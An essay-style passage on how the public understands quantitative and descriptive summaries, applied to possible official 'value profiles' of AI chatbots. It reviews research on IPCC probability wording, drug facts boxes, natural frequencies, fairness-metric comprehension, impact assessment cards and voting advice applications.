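A value profile can describe a leaning in words, such as "strongly favours", or in numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses set phrases to express probability. "Very likely" means more than 90 per cent and "virtually certain" more than 99 per cent. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries and 17 languages understood such phrases. Participants read that it was "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain would become more frequent, and most took this to mean a probability of around 70 per cent, Fordham University reported.

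Only 27 per cent of the roughly 10,000 participants interpreted the IPCC's probability phrases as intended, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. That rose to 40 per cent when the numerical range appeared with the words, so most people still misread them. The numbers helped most with the most extreme phrases, doubling the rate of correct readings.

People interpreted the phrases as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC meant, so they underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. If voters do the same with a profile, they will take "almost always supports" to mean something like "usually supports" and underestimate a strong slant. In an earlier American experiment, people's interpretations also varied with their ideology and their views on climate change. This is a particular danger for a profile of political values, because readers on the left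 and right could interpret the same adverb differently.

Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC print a range beside each probability phrase, as in "Likely (65%–75%)", and let authors narrow the range where the evidence allows. A profile could do the same, as in "usually supports (70 to 80 answers in 100)".

In Lemmon and colleagues' study, by contrast, people did better with a label that had no percentages. That label also had red lettering, so the missing percentages may not explain the result. The tasks differed too. Picking the healthiest of three foods only requires ranking them, and "low" and "high" are enough for that, but saying how probable a heat wave is requires a quantity. Voters could reasonably want a ranking when they compare two models and a quantity when they ask how often a chatbot will take a side.

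Medical researchers have had some success in presenting numbers to the public. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed the Drug Facts Box, a one-page table that shows figures for a drug's benefits and harms side by side. In one of their trials, published in 2009, about 230 people compared two heartburn drugs. Sixty-eight per cent of those who saw the boxes chose the more effective drug, against 31 per cent of those who saw the standard small print from the drugs' advertisements.

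*Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a 2026 review that Woloshin co-wrote, reproduces the box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The box shows that the two main trials, analysed together, found no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning. Next to this result, it lists the rates of serious harms such as brain swelling and bleeding. A reader who saw only one half of the box would badly misjudge the drug.

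It is less clear that the table itself helped. *Risk communication in tables versus text* points out that most earlier studies of such boxes did not compare them with a text containing the same facts. A good prose summary might have done as well, since an official leaflet is long, hard to read and may omit the figures. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that a review for a guideline on health information found only two small randomised trials, and that the guideline made no clear recommendation. For value profiles, the safer lesson is to select the few facts that matter and put them side by side, whether or not they go in a table.

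### Natural frequencies

The same numbers can be much easier to use in one form than in another. The best-known example comes from Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist who studies how people reason about risk. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease. A test detects 90 per cent of those who have it, but also gives a positive result for 9 per cent of those who don't. If someone tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

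Many people answer 90 per cent. The correct answer comes from Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of being ill and testing positive by the total probability of testing positive:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

Gigerenzer's alternative is to count people, a format he calls natural frequencies:

- Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and 9 of them test positive.
- Of the 990 who are healthy, about 89 also test positive.
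- So 98 people test positive, and 9 of those 98 are ill, or about 9 per cent.

Both versions contain the same information. In the first, the percentages refer to three different groups (everyone, the ill and the healthy). The reader has to notice this and weight each figure by the size of its group. In the second, all the counts come from the same 1,000 people, so they are already weighted. The reader only has to add 9 and 89, and can see that false alarms greatly outnumber real cases.

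Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems of this kind in 1995. The students answered 16 per cent correctly when the problems used probabilities and 46 per cent when they used natural frequencies. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled 20 years of such experiments in 2017 and found lower scores, about 4 per cent with probabilities and 24 per cent with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies helped a lot, but roughly three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong with them.

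The same problem can arise with AI. An automated checker for politically slanted answers might be as accurate as the medical test. If 10 in every 1,000 of a chatbot's answers were slanted, the checker would flag 98, and 89 of those would be fair. A profile that reported "98 answers flagged by a checker that catches 90 per cent of slanted answers" would make the chatbot look about ten times as biased as it is. Most entries in a profile don't involve this kind of reasoning, but counts can still make them clearer. Readers can easily see how often a model takes no side if the profile says "In 100 conversations about tax, the model argued for higher taxes in 40, for lower taxes in 15 and for neither in 45".

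### Why nobody can grade values like salt

Food labels can give grades because there is broad agreement about whether more or less of a nutrient is better. Nearly everyone who eats packaged food, for example, would benefit from eating less salt. *Front-of-package label designs* (Nestle, 2026) quotes the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, promising a label with "maybe, a green light, a red light, or a yellow light". A shopper can act on a red light without knowing what salt does to the body.

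People disagree about which values are better, so colour-coding them would not be neutral. For example, Gao and colleagues' chart for GPT-4o lists religion as "not very important". Colouring that entry red would favour religious readers, colouring it green would favour secular ones, and colouring it yellow would present indifference to religion as a mild fault.

A single score has the same problem, but it is harder to see. Suppose one model is 4 points left of centre on taxation and 4 points right of centre on immigration, while another is exactly at the centre on both. If the two issues count equally, both models score zero. If taxation counts double, the first model is 1.3 points to the left, and if immigration counts double, it is 1.3 points to the right. Whoever chooses the weights has to decide which issue matters more, and voters disagree about that. The choice of centre is political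 too, as Fisher and colleagues argued.

Like grades for an AI system's values, food labels involve judgement, but nutritionists can check their formulas against people's health. They have to decide how much sugar should count against fibre, and they don't all use the same formula. Grummon and colleagues based their spectrum labels on one scoring system and judged shoppers' baskets by another. People whose diets score well on the second, a British system, are less likely to develop cardiovascular disease. No comparable measurement could establish that a chatbot ought to rank freedom above security, as GPT-4o did.

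Colours on a label can confuse people even when experts agree on whether more or less of a nutrient is better. In focus groups, the FDA tried labels that covered both nutrients people should limit, such as sodium, and nutrients they should get enough of, such as fibre. Red meant a high level of sodium but a low level of fibre, and participants struggled to interpret it. Readers of a coloured value profile would have to work out which values its designer wanted more of, and they might disagree with the designer.

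Some parts of a profile can still be graded, such as the quality of its evidence. Voters of every party have reason to prefer results that hold up when a question is reworded, tests that match how the public will use the system, and checks by someone other than the developer. A green light for these qualities would not take a side on religion or tax. An advocacy group can also openly grade models by its own standards, but a government that put those grades on an official label would be adopting the group's politics.

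This restriction rules out the approach behind spectrum labels, which had the smallest literacy gap in Huang's experiment and were the only labels that improved what people bought. Spectrum labels work because shoppers don't have to judge the product themselves. With an official profile of an AI's values, voters must read a description of the model's positions and decide which ones they welcome.

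## How well people understand information about AI systems

Researchers have tested food labels on many thousands of people, but they have rarely checked what the public understands about AI systems. Studies of AI documents also tend to measure something other than understanding. A developer who shows people the entry for Model X could ask them how often the model takes no side on income differences and count the right answers, which would measure tested comprehension. Or the developer could ask whether they found the entry clear (self-reported comprehension), whether they liked it better than a longer document (preference), or whether they would now rely on the model (trust). These measures can move in opposite directions, since a very clear entry that reveals a strong slant should lower many readers' trust.

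### A test of fairness rules

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020), an early and unusually careful study, tested how well people understand mathematical rules for fairness. Developers use these rules to check whether an AI system treats groups equally, for example when it ranks job applicants. The researchers surveyed 147 American adults, some of whom read about a manager at a sales company who has 100 applicants and will make 10 offers. The manager must follow a rule called demographic parity, under which women must receive 30 per cent of the offers if they make up 30 per cent of the applicants. The researchers used a human manager so that people's feelings about algorithms would not affect their answers.

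Participants then answered nine questions with the rule still on the screen. In one, they had to work out how many of 200 female applicants must get offers if 10 of 100 male applicants do (20). In another, they had to say whether the rule always lets the manager choose only the best-qualified applicants. It doesn't, because if all the best applicants were men, some offers would still have to go to women.

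The average score was 6.2 out of 9. That sounds respectable, but people can score quite well on this test by guessing. Two of the questions had four options and seven had two, so someone who guessed every answer would expect to score:

2 × 1/4 + 7 × 1/2 = 4.0

The average participant therefore earned 2.2 (44 per cent) of the 5 points available above the score expected from guessing. The 57 people who read the hiring story averaged 5.86. The others read about staff awards or a school art project, and their scores did not differ reliably from the hiring group's.

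For a second survey, of 349 people, the researchers kept the hiring story, added pictures and gave each person one of four rules:

- **Demographic parity:** the same share of male and female applicants get offers.
- **Equal false negative rates:** the same share of qualified men and qualified women miss out on an offer.
- **Equal false positive rates:** the same share of unqualified men and unqualified women get offers.
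- **Equalized odds:** the false negative rates match, and so do the false positive rates.

This time, people who did well on one question often did badly on others, which suggests that some questions were poor measures of understanding. The researchers dropped the worst ones, leaving between four and eight for each rule. The average score on the remaining questions was 53 per cent. Guessing would have scored between 38 and 44 per cent, depending on the rule, so the average participant was about a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Some participants may have misread the rule rather than guessed, since a person who confidently applies the wrong rule can score below chance.

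The rule about false negatives was the hardest. Scores for it were 11 percentage points lower than for demographic parity, after allowing for education. Up to about half of this gap could be an artefact, because the questions left for the false negative rule were harder to guess. But participants' comments also suggest real confusion. Several could not see why a company would turn down qualified people at all. (*Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) cites the survey as evidence that equalized odds is hard to understand, but that rule's lower score was not statistically reliable once the researchers corrected for the number of models they had tested.)

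The same rule can be worded more naturally as "qualified men and women have the same chance of an offer". If 30 per cent of qualified men and 30 per cent of qualified women miss out, then 70 per cent of each group get offers, so the two wordings are equivalent. Saha and colleagues did not test this version. Anyone writing a value profile faces similar choices, such as whether to report how often a model refuses a question or how often it answers.

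Education made a larger difference than the choice of rule. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than people who had not finished high school. The average participant scored above guessing by less than that. About 43 per cent of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 29 per cent of American adults at the time, so the public would probably have scored lower.

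Many entries in a value profile should be easier to understand than these rules. Readers don't have to work out shares of a subgroup to understand "the model ranked freedom above security". But an entry such as "of the users who asked for its opinion, 40 per cent got one" is a share of a subgroup, like a false negative rate, and readers may well struggle with it.

### Why approval may not mean consent

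People who understood the fairness rules less well tended to object to them less. In the first survey, participants who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.02 on the test, while those who agreed with it averaged 5.50; guessing would score 4. The link was much weaker in the second survey. The correlation between liking a rule and understanding it was −0.11, so comprehension accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in liking.

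Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule can also see its drawbacks. Demographic parity, for instance, can force a company to hire unqualified men if no qualified men apply. Some supporters may also have been approving of a different rule from the one they read. Half of the participants in the second survey said they had answered at least partly from their own ideas of fairness. These people were worse at explaining the actual rule, and they disliked it less. Neither survey can show that misunderstanding caused the approval, because careful readers may be more critical in general, and the researchers did not teach the rule to some people and compare them with the rest.

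Even so, the finding is a good reason not to treat public approval of an AI system as informed consent. Suppose a government publishes a profile of its benefits chatbot and surveys 1,000 people. Of the 400 who pass a comprehension test, 45 per cent approve of the chatbot's values, compared with 65 per cent of the 600 who fail. The government could truthfully announce that 57 per cent of the public approves, although most of the people who understood the profile do not. These figures are invented, and the gap would be smaller if the link were as weak as in the second survey. Misunderstanding a value profile could also lower approval, for example if religious voters took "religion: not very important" to mean that a chatbot was hostile to them. Reporting approval separately for people who passed the test would reveal either problem.

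A yes or no answer can be ambiguous even when people have thought about the question. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) asked people about fairness rules for software that predicts the risk of child maltreatment. Some took the question to be whether meeting the rule would be enough to make the software fair, while others thought it was whether software that broke the rule must be unfair, or whether the law should require the rule. A person could consistently answer yes to one of these questions and no to another.

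Much of the other research on fairness rules measures people's preferences. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) found that people choosing between three definitions for loan decisions tended to prefer "calibrated fairness", which roughly means treating applicants in proportion to their merit. In later studies of recruitment and child protection, participants viewed equalized odds favourably. A developer can learn from these results which rule people find attractive as described, but not whether they would still choose it if they knew what it implied.

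The closest thing to a recent replication is *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), in which 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers used a dashboard, designed with non-technical people, that showed whether a hiring system was biased. How well participants thought they understood the fairness measures was only weakly related to how well they did. The employees judged their own understanding no more accurately than the job seekers did, which gives little support to the hope that experts can at least tell when they are confused. Only time spent predicted whether participants correctly identified the group the system was biased against, though with 70 participants the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of understanding.

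The researchers recommend giving more weight to people who understand the measures when combining preferences into a policy. This would be hard to defend for public decisions. If education predicts comprehension, as Saha and colleagues found, the weighting would shift influence towards graduates and away from people who may be more exposed to a biased system. It is also impossible in an election, where every vote counts equally. The researchers also suggest testing people before a group discussion and then correcting their misunderstandings, which is much more attractive because it leaves everyone with the same say.

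### A one-page card against a full report

Someone who fails a test on fairness rules could still make good use of a simpler document. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) examines what people can do with information about an AI system. The researchers designed a one-page card with the help of 12 people in focus groups. It gives a system's purpose, its risk level under the European Union's AI Act, its benefits and risks, the data it uses and where to complain. They compared the card with a longer, conventional impact assessment report on the same topics.

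The 235 participants, who lived in the United States, were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 ordinary people chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and race. Each person considered two imaginary supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises customers' faces and a camera that reads number plates in the car park. They received the card for one system and the report for the other. Ordinary participants wrote to the supermarket to ask it to remove the system or thank it for installing it, and gave their reasons. The specialists wrote to an ethics committee. All participants chose whether to support the system.

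All three groups wrote better emails with the card:

| Group | Email quality with report (out of 5) | Email quality with card | Usability of report (out of 100) | Usability of card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 1.91 | 2.92 | 49 | 63 |
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 59 | 67 |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 58 | 69 |

Ordinary people also made more arguments with the card (2.34 on average, up from 1.57) and finished about a minute sooner. Their emails were better than those that developers and compliance experts wrote from the full report, so for this task a good summary helped more than professional experience. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish a value profile, because voters will not have that experience.

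The card also widened the gap between ordinary people and specialists. Ordinary people scored 0.26 points below developers and 0.40 below compliance experts with the report, and 0.61 and 0.67 points below them with the card. As the food studies showed, information can help everyone and still help stronger readers more. Part of the gap here may come from the task, though, because the scoring gave credit for discussing risks and the measures taken against them. An ethics committee would expect that discussion, but a customer thanking a supermarket might reasonably leave it out.

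Two of the paper's authors rated the emails, which is a weakness because they had an interest in the card's success. They did not know whether a writer had used the card or the report, and they agreed on 85 per cent of their ratings. But an email that echoed the card's phrases could have revealed which one the writer had used. A replication with outside raters would settle the matter fairly cheaply. The improvement was about one point on a five-point scale, so bias in the ratings is unlikely to explain all of it.

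The emails measured a practical kind of comprehension, since a high score required a specific recommendation backed by varied arguments from the document. Participants did not answer factual questions, and the raters did not judge whether a writer had reached the right verdict, which would have been difficult because sensible people disagree about face recognition in shops.

The card's designers had already sorted the information into benefits and risks, which helped readers a lot with the arguments. An official value profile can't sort its entries this way, for the same reason it can't colour them red and green. A citizen writing to an official about a chatbot's values would have to sort the information alone, so the improvement might be smaller.

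Usability and preference are separate results. Seventy per cent of ordinary participants preferred the card and 30 per cent preferred the report, but some who liked the card's brevity also suspected that it left out something important. Bogucka and colleagues describe a similar tension in a 2023 study by Vanessa Bracamonte and colleagues, who showed short and long model cards to people without technical expertise. Readers found the long versions less understandable, but the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. A developer who cared most about trust might therefore choose the longer card even though readers found it harder to understand. The study measured readers' impressions, so it doesn't show which version they understood better.

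### When readers say a label is clear

Patients are one of the few groups of ordinary people for whom researchers have designed AI labels. Zhu (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, surveyed 340 American patients about labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In one experiment, each patient rated four labels. In 84.2 per cent of the ratings, patients agreed that the label was easy to understand, but Zhu did not test whether they had understood it.

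This figure may overstate how well patients understood the labels. In 26.7 per cent of ratings, patients also agreed that reading the label was too mentally demanding. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so in at least a tenth of ratings patients must have called the same label both easy to understand and too demanding. Some of them were probably answering without much thought. The sample was also highly educated. Of those who gave their education, 78 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree and only about 1 per cent had gone no further than high school.

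In the other experiment, patients chose between pairs of devices whose labels differed in up to eight items. The researchers calculated how much each item raised the chance that a patient would trust a device and the chance that they would use it.

| Item on the label | Change in trust (percentage points) | Change in willingness to use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval mentioned | +19.3 | +13.3 |
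| High rather than low accuracy | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Checks by a health professional mentioned | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Advantage over usual care mentioned | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Patients must opt in to data sharing, rather than opt out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Expert endorsement mentioned | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| External rather than internal validation | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive rather than reactive safety checks | +0.1 (no reliable effect) | +0.7 (no reliable effect) |

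Patients' preference for more accurate devices suggests that they read the figures and responded sensibly. Their near-indifference to external validation is harder to interpret. External validation means testing the device on patients other than those its makers studied, and it provides important evidence that the device will work for a new user. Patients may have understood this and not cared, or the term may have meant little to them. A single comprehension question could have shown which explanation was right.

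Literacy made a large difference here too. Information about high accuracy raised trust by 22.0 points among patients who were good at reading health information, but by only 11.1 points among those who were less so. For regulatory approval, the figures were 25.1 and 13.6 points. A value profile could similarly lead confident readers to change their minds about a chatbot while others do not.

Interviews can uncover misunderstandings that rating scales miss. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people labels for image-recognition models. The labels were designed to look like the European Union's energy labels for appliances. Participants generally liked them, and one said they made it possible to decide immediately. But their comments showed that several had misread the labels. One person took "robustness", which here meant resistance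 to deliberately altered images, to mean that the model rarely made things up. Others could not tell how the separate measures produced the overall grade, or what green was supposed to mean for them.

Eleven of the 16 participants had built or trained models themselves, and only one was a beginner, so the general public would probably not do better with the same labels. Fischer and colleagues also noticed that participants talked more about energy use after seeing it on the label than they had when discussing their work in general. If a value profile has the same effect, the choice of which issues to include will influence which ones voters think about, even if every entry is accurate and neutrally worded.

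A document can also reassure people who have barely read it. For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 users of chatbots and similar tools. Thirteen said they skimmed companies' official documents for security and privacy information, and two had an AI tool summarise the documents. One user felt "a little bit better" after looking at the privacy policies, despite not understanding everything and quickly getting bored. Only two users described this kind of reassurance, while eight doubted that the information was credible. Still, a company that surveyed its users about a value profile would count a reassured reader as a success, even if that reader hadn't understood the profile.

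### Acting on a quality score

People can use a simple number when it is obvious whether higher or lower is better. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, set up a simulated market in which participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, participants could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. When the researchers disclosed each system's accuracy, participants avoided most of the bad ones and did better overall, although the benefit shrank when bad systems were very common.

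Participants did not make ideal choices even when they had all the information they needed. In one condition, they saw both a system's accuracy and the quality of its data. They avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. As a result, they earned around 20 per cent less than they could have by always delegating. They apparently understood which systems were good but were too cautious about using them.

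This experiment measured behaviour, and it comes closer than the others to testing selective response. Its participants also all wanted the same thing, a more accurate system, which is an advantage that a value profile lacks.

### Testing a profile before publishing it

Developers of new public summaries often start with evidence other than comprehension tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that presents the results of AI tests in a detailed mode for researchers and a plain-language mode for regulators and other non-technical readers. The plain mode translates technical language very well. For example, it turns a warning about reproducibility into a statement that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. People who tried the tool in interviews praised it, but liking the tool doesn't show that they understood the results.

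*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) offers the public "AI nutrition labels" that summarise how ten models affect users' wellbeing, based on 809 measures. The researchers checked the AI judge that produces the scores against human experts, and most experts agreed with it in 83.3 per cent of the conversations reviewed. This supports the accuracy of the scores, but finding out whether parents or teachers would read the labels correctly requires testing the labels with them.

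A developer could test the entry for Model X much as Saha and colleagues tested fairness rules. The developer could ask readers how many times out of 100 the model took a side when it was free to stay neutral (60), and whether the entry shows how the model would advise someone claiming benefits (it doesn't). Another question could be whether an average of 3.5 for another model, measured the same way, would show that the two models differ (it wouldn't). Giving four options for each question would lower the expected score from guessing to 25 per cent.

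Such a test needs more people than most of these studies had. If half of readers understand one version of a profile and 60 per cent understand another, detecting the difference reliably takes roughly 400 readers of each version. The sample should include enough people without degrees for their results to be reported separately, since theirs are the results an average score is most likely to hide.

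## Comparing a profile with one's own values: lessons from voting advice tools

A reader who passes such a test knows what a model favours, but still has to work out how far its positions are from their own, which is easy with one entry and very hard with 25. Voters already use online tools for a similar task. These tools, called voting advice applications, compare a voter's answers on policy questions with the positions of parties or candidates, and their use is the closest thing to a large-scale trial of ordinary voters using value profiles. *Enhancing Voting Advice Applications* (van Veggel, Kamoen and Liebrecht, 2026) traces them to a 1989 paper exercise for Dutch secondary-school pupils. The Dutch tool StemWijzer was used 9.1 million times before the 2023 election, and Germany's Wahl-O-Mat 26 million times before the 2025 election, though these counts include some repeat use. *Do Voting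 Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* (Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues) reports that more than half of voters used such tools before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden.

### How the tools work

The developers first choose usually 25 to 30 statements, such as "People aged 65 and older should be able to travel for free on trains". Tools differ in who then decides where each party stands on each statement. In StemWijzer, the parties write their own positions. The developers of Kieskompas, another Dutch tool, work from manifestos and other documents that the parties point them to. For WhoGetsMyVote, a British tool that Germann and colleagues ran before the 2024 general election, experts coded the positions.

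The voter then responds to the same statements. WhoGetsMyVote uses a five-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", while StemWijzer offers "agree", "disagree", "neither" or skipping the statement. A formula turns the gaps between the voter's answers and each party's positions into a single distance. WhoGetsMyVote ranks the parties in a bar chart, from closest to most distant. Kieskompas places the voter and the parties on a map with two axes, one from left to right on the economy and the other from progressive to conservative.

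Developers make political choices at each of these steps. A tool with no statement about immigration, for instance, cannot separate two parties that differ only on immigration. In the doctoral thesis *Empowering Citizens in the Digital Age*, Bruinsma found that rewording a statement from positive to negative changed people's answers and their match with the parties. Fossen and Van Der Brink (2016), in *When using Voter Advice Applications, citizens should be aware ...*, object that the tools are nevertheless presented as objective sources.

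### Same answers, different winner

The choice of formula can decide which party, or which AI system, comes out on top. Suppose a voter and two AI systems have all responded to five statements, where 1 means "completely disagree" and 5 means "completely agree":

| Statement | Voter | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should reduce income differences | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Immigration rules should be looser | 2 | 3 | 2 |
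| Freedom matters more than security | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Religion should have a bigger place in public life | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Abortion should be legal | 5 | 5 | 2 |

System A differs from the voter by one point on four statements. System B matches the voter exactly on four statements and differs by three points on abortion.

The simplest formula adds up the differences. Researchers call the result the city-block distance, because it resembles a walk along a grid of streets:

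- System A: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4
- System B: 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 3

System B is closer. The main alternative is the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance, which squares each difference, adds the squares and takes the square root:

- System A: √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 0²) = 2
- System B: √(0² + 0² + 0² + 0² + 3²) = 3

Now System A is closer. Squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones that add up to the same total.

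Many tools also let voters mark the issues they care about most. If this voter doubles the weight of abortion, System B's summed distance rises from 3 to 6 while System A's stays at 4, so the first ranking also reverses.

Bruinsma suggests that adding the differences (city-block distance) makes sense when the issues are independent of one another, and that straight-line distance suits issues on which opinions tend to go together. Nobody has settled which formula matches how voters themselves think about closeness. Most political scientists use straight-line distance, whereas psychological research leans towards city-block distance.

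The voter does not see these calculations. Tools commonly convert the distance into a percentage, for example by comparing it with the largest gap the scale allows. With summed differences, the voter would see a match of 85 per cent for System B and 80 per cent for System A. With straight-line distances, the match would be 78 per cent for System A and 66 per cent for System B. A tool that counted only identical answers would give System B 80 per cent and System A 20 per cent. A voter who cares strongly about legal abortion could therefore choose System B, which opposes it, after using a tool based on the first or third method.

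Voters could notice disagreements hidden by a match percentage if they looked at the individual positions, which many tools provide, but Germann and colleagues note that many users never open them. For an AI system, one sentence would be more informative than the percentage: "System B gave the same answers as you on four issues and took the opposite side on abortion."

### Answering without understanding

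Any formula depends on voters giving meaningful answers. Kamoen and Holleman (2017), in *I don't get it. Response difficulties in answering political attitude statements*, tested this by asking 60 people in Utrecht to think aloud while they used StemWijzer or Kieskompas before the 2014 municipal elections. Participants showed clear signs of not understanding a statement in 20 per cent of cases, or about six of 30 statements each, even though 55 of the 60 had attended university or were studying there.

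About a third of the problems came from missing background knowledge. For instance, people understood that a statement proposed raising a housing tax but did not know how high the tax already was. Others came from unfamiliar terms, such as "welfare work", and from place names. A statement about building houses in the Rijnenburg polder caused problems 29 times among the 60 participants. Negative wording caused few problems, but people often failed to notice them. One participant who wanted better road access to the city agreed with the statement that a motorway should *not* be widened.

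Participants hardly ever looked anything up. Across 1,800 answers, they went to the internet 26 times, and one person accounted for nine of those. StemWijzer had a menu explaining the parties' positions, but its users opened it once in 600 answers. When something was unclear, most people guessed at its meaning and carried on. One participant reasoned that a polder sounded like a place that floods, so it was probably bad for houses.

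People took a side 88 per cent of the time when they understood a statement, but only 44 per cent of the time when they didn't. In the latter case, 33 per cent chose the neutral answer and 23 per cent chose "no opinion". These two answers feel similar to a confused voter, but the tools score them differently. "No opinion" removes the statement from the calculation, while a neutral answer counts as a real position. Choosing 3 out of confusion therefore pushes a voter towards parties in the middle, because it is a perfect match with any party at 3 and two points away from parties at 1 and 5.

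Kamoen and Holleman also analysed the answers of 357,858 people who used Kieskompas in 34 municipalities. Naming a specific street or district more than doubled the share of "no opinion" answers, from a base of about 2 per cent, and raised the share of neutral answers by about 5 percentage points. These results support the interview findings with a far larger and more natural sample, although a neutral answer can also be sincere.

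Some of this difficulty is hard to avoid. Nearly every party will agree that money should go to the environment, so developers add a condition such as "even if this means cutting expenses on culture". The condition brings out differences between the parties but makes the statement harder to process. Developers of an AI questionnaire would face the same trade-off, since most chatbots give similar answers to easy questions.

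Explanations are an obvious remedy, but someone has to write them. Van Veggel and colleagues held 20 interviews about this in two large Dutch municipalities, 18 with local parties and two with council registrars. Few interviewees objected in principle to definitions and descriptions of the current situation, though people in 15 interviews wanted them adapted to the municipality. Arguments for and against each statement were more contentious. People in 13 interviews liked the idea of listing the arguments without party names. People in 16 interviews wanted the arguments to come from the parties, while those in only five favoured independent experts.

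Interviewees disagreed about which arguments a voting advice tool should include. One pointed out that choosing the most common arguments would leave out those of more extreme parties. About half wanted to exclude emotional arguments, while the other half thought this would misrepresent the debate. Another interviewee noticed that a sample screen gave three arguments for each side, but used four lines of text for one side and three for the other, and thought this difference alone could sway people.

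These interviews show what politicians, who have a stake in the outcome, would accept. One welcomed the chance to "campaign a little". The interviews don't show whether voters would understand more. *In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026) reports two experiments in which people who could get explanations from a chatbot felt better informed but knew no more facts. An AI profile would also lack a ready source of rival arguments. A developer could collect the arguments Dutch parties make against one another in public, but AI companies seldom debate whether a model should rank freedom above security.

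### Bars, maps and spider charts

Voters can also misread the result. A spider chart has one axis per theme, radiating from a centre, and a line joins the scores to form a shape. The voter compares their own shape with a party's. Bruinsma lists several ways this can mislead. Doubling every score quadruples the shape's area, so differences look bigger than they are. The area also depends on the order of the axes. With four axes, scores of 4, 4, 1 and 1 enclose an area of 12.5 units, but if the designer reorders the axes so that the scores run 4, 1, 4, 1, the area shrinks to 8. Two shapes can also have equal areas even when the voter and the party disagree on every theme.

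In an online experiment for Bruinsma's thesis, people struggled with some basic tasks on the charts that voting advice tools use, and they interpreted popular designs in different ways. Bruinsma recommends plain bars instead, with the voter and the party side by side for each theme.

Maps have a different weakness. They reduce dozens of answers to two numbers, so opposite answers can cancel out, as they can in a single slant score. A voter and a party that disagree about every economic proposal may still appear at the same point. *Spatial models in voting advice applications* compared tools from several countries that used the same two axes and concluded that this standard map misses significant differences between parties.

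A bar chart and a map can give different advice from the same answers. In Bruinsma's example from the Dutch tool Stem-Consult, the party GL was the clear winner in the bar chart with a score of 54, ahead of DENK with 44, but the two were equally close to the voter on the map. D66 shared third place in the bar chart but was far from the voter on the map.

There is little evidence on whether such differences in display change votes. In a student thesis, *Voting advice applications*, Harks (2020) showed people bar charts, maps and spider charts, and found that they departed from their original party choice most often after seeing the map. The sample was mostly young, female and fairly well educated. In *Visualizing Opinion Space in Voting Advice Applications*, Verboom, Mchedlidze and colleagues (2025) compared the Kieskompas map with a newer type that has no fixed axes and places people near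 others who gave similar answers to all 30 statements. They found no evidence that the display affected vote choice among 382 people in the Netherlands.

The newer map preserves more of the information, but people learned less from it. Verboom and colleagues asked participants how seven parties had responded to three statements, 21 answers in all. When the maps had sliders for adjusting their own answers, people averaged 6.7 correct answers after using the Kieskompas map and 6.1 after using the newer one. This difference was barely statistically significant, and scores with the newer map were not clearly lower than with Kieskompas's normal version, which has no sliders. The low scores are more striking than the difference between the maps, since people got only about a third of the answers right even with the best display.

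The axes also affected how people described themselves. Those who saw labels such as "left" and "progressive" tended to explain their position in ideological terms, while users of the newer map more often mentioned nearby parties or shared opinions. A map of AI systems with a left-right axis would probably encourage even voters who care mainly about privacy to think of chatbots as left or right.

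### Do the tools change how people vote?

People who use voting advice applications are more likely to vote than people who don't. This is weak evidence that the tools increase turnout, because people who follow politics are more likely both to use them and to vote. Experiments address this by randomly choosing who gets the tool, or at least who is invited to use it.

Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, pooled 55 estimates from 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. They expressed the effects on turnout and vote choice as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect:

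| Outcome | All studies | Randomised experiments only |
|---|---|---|
| Voting at all | 1.87 (1.50 to 2.33) | 1.24 (0.90 to 1.72) |
| Changing one's vote | 1.44 (1.16 to 1.78) | 1.04 (0.87 to 1.25) |

If 75 out of 100 non-users vote, a ratio of 1.87 means that about 85 out of 100 users do, and a ratio of 1.24 means that about 79 do. Both ranges for the experiments include 1, so the experiments alone do not establish any effect.

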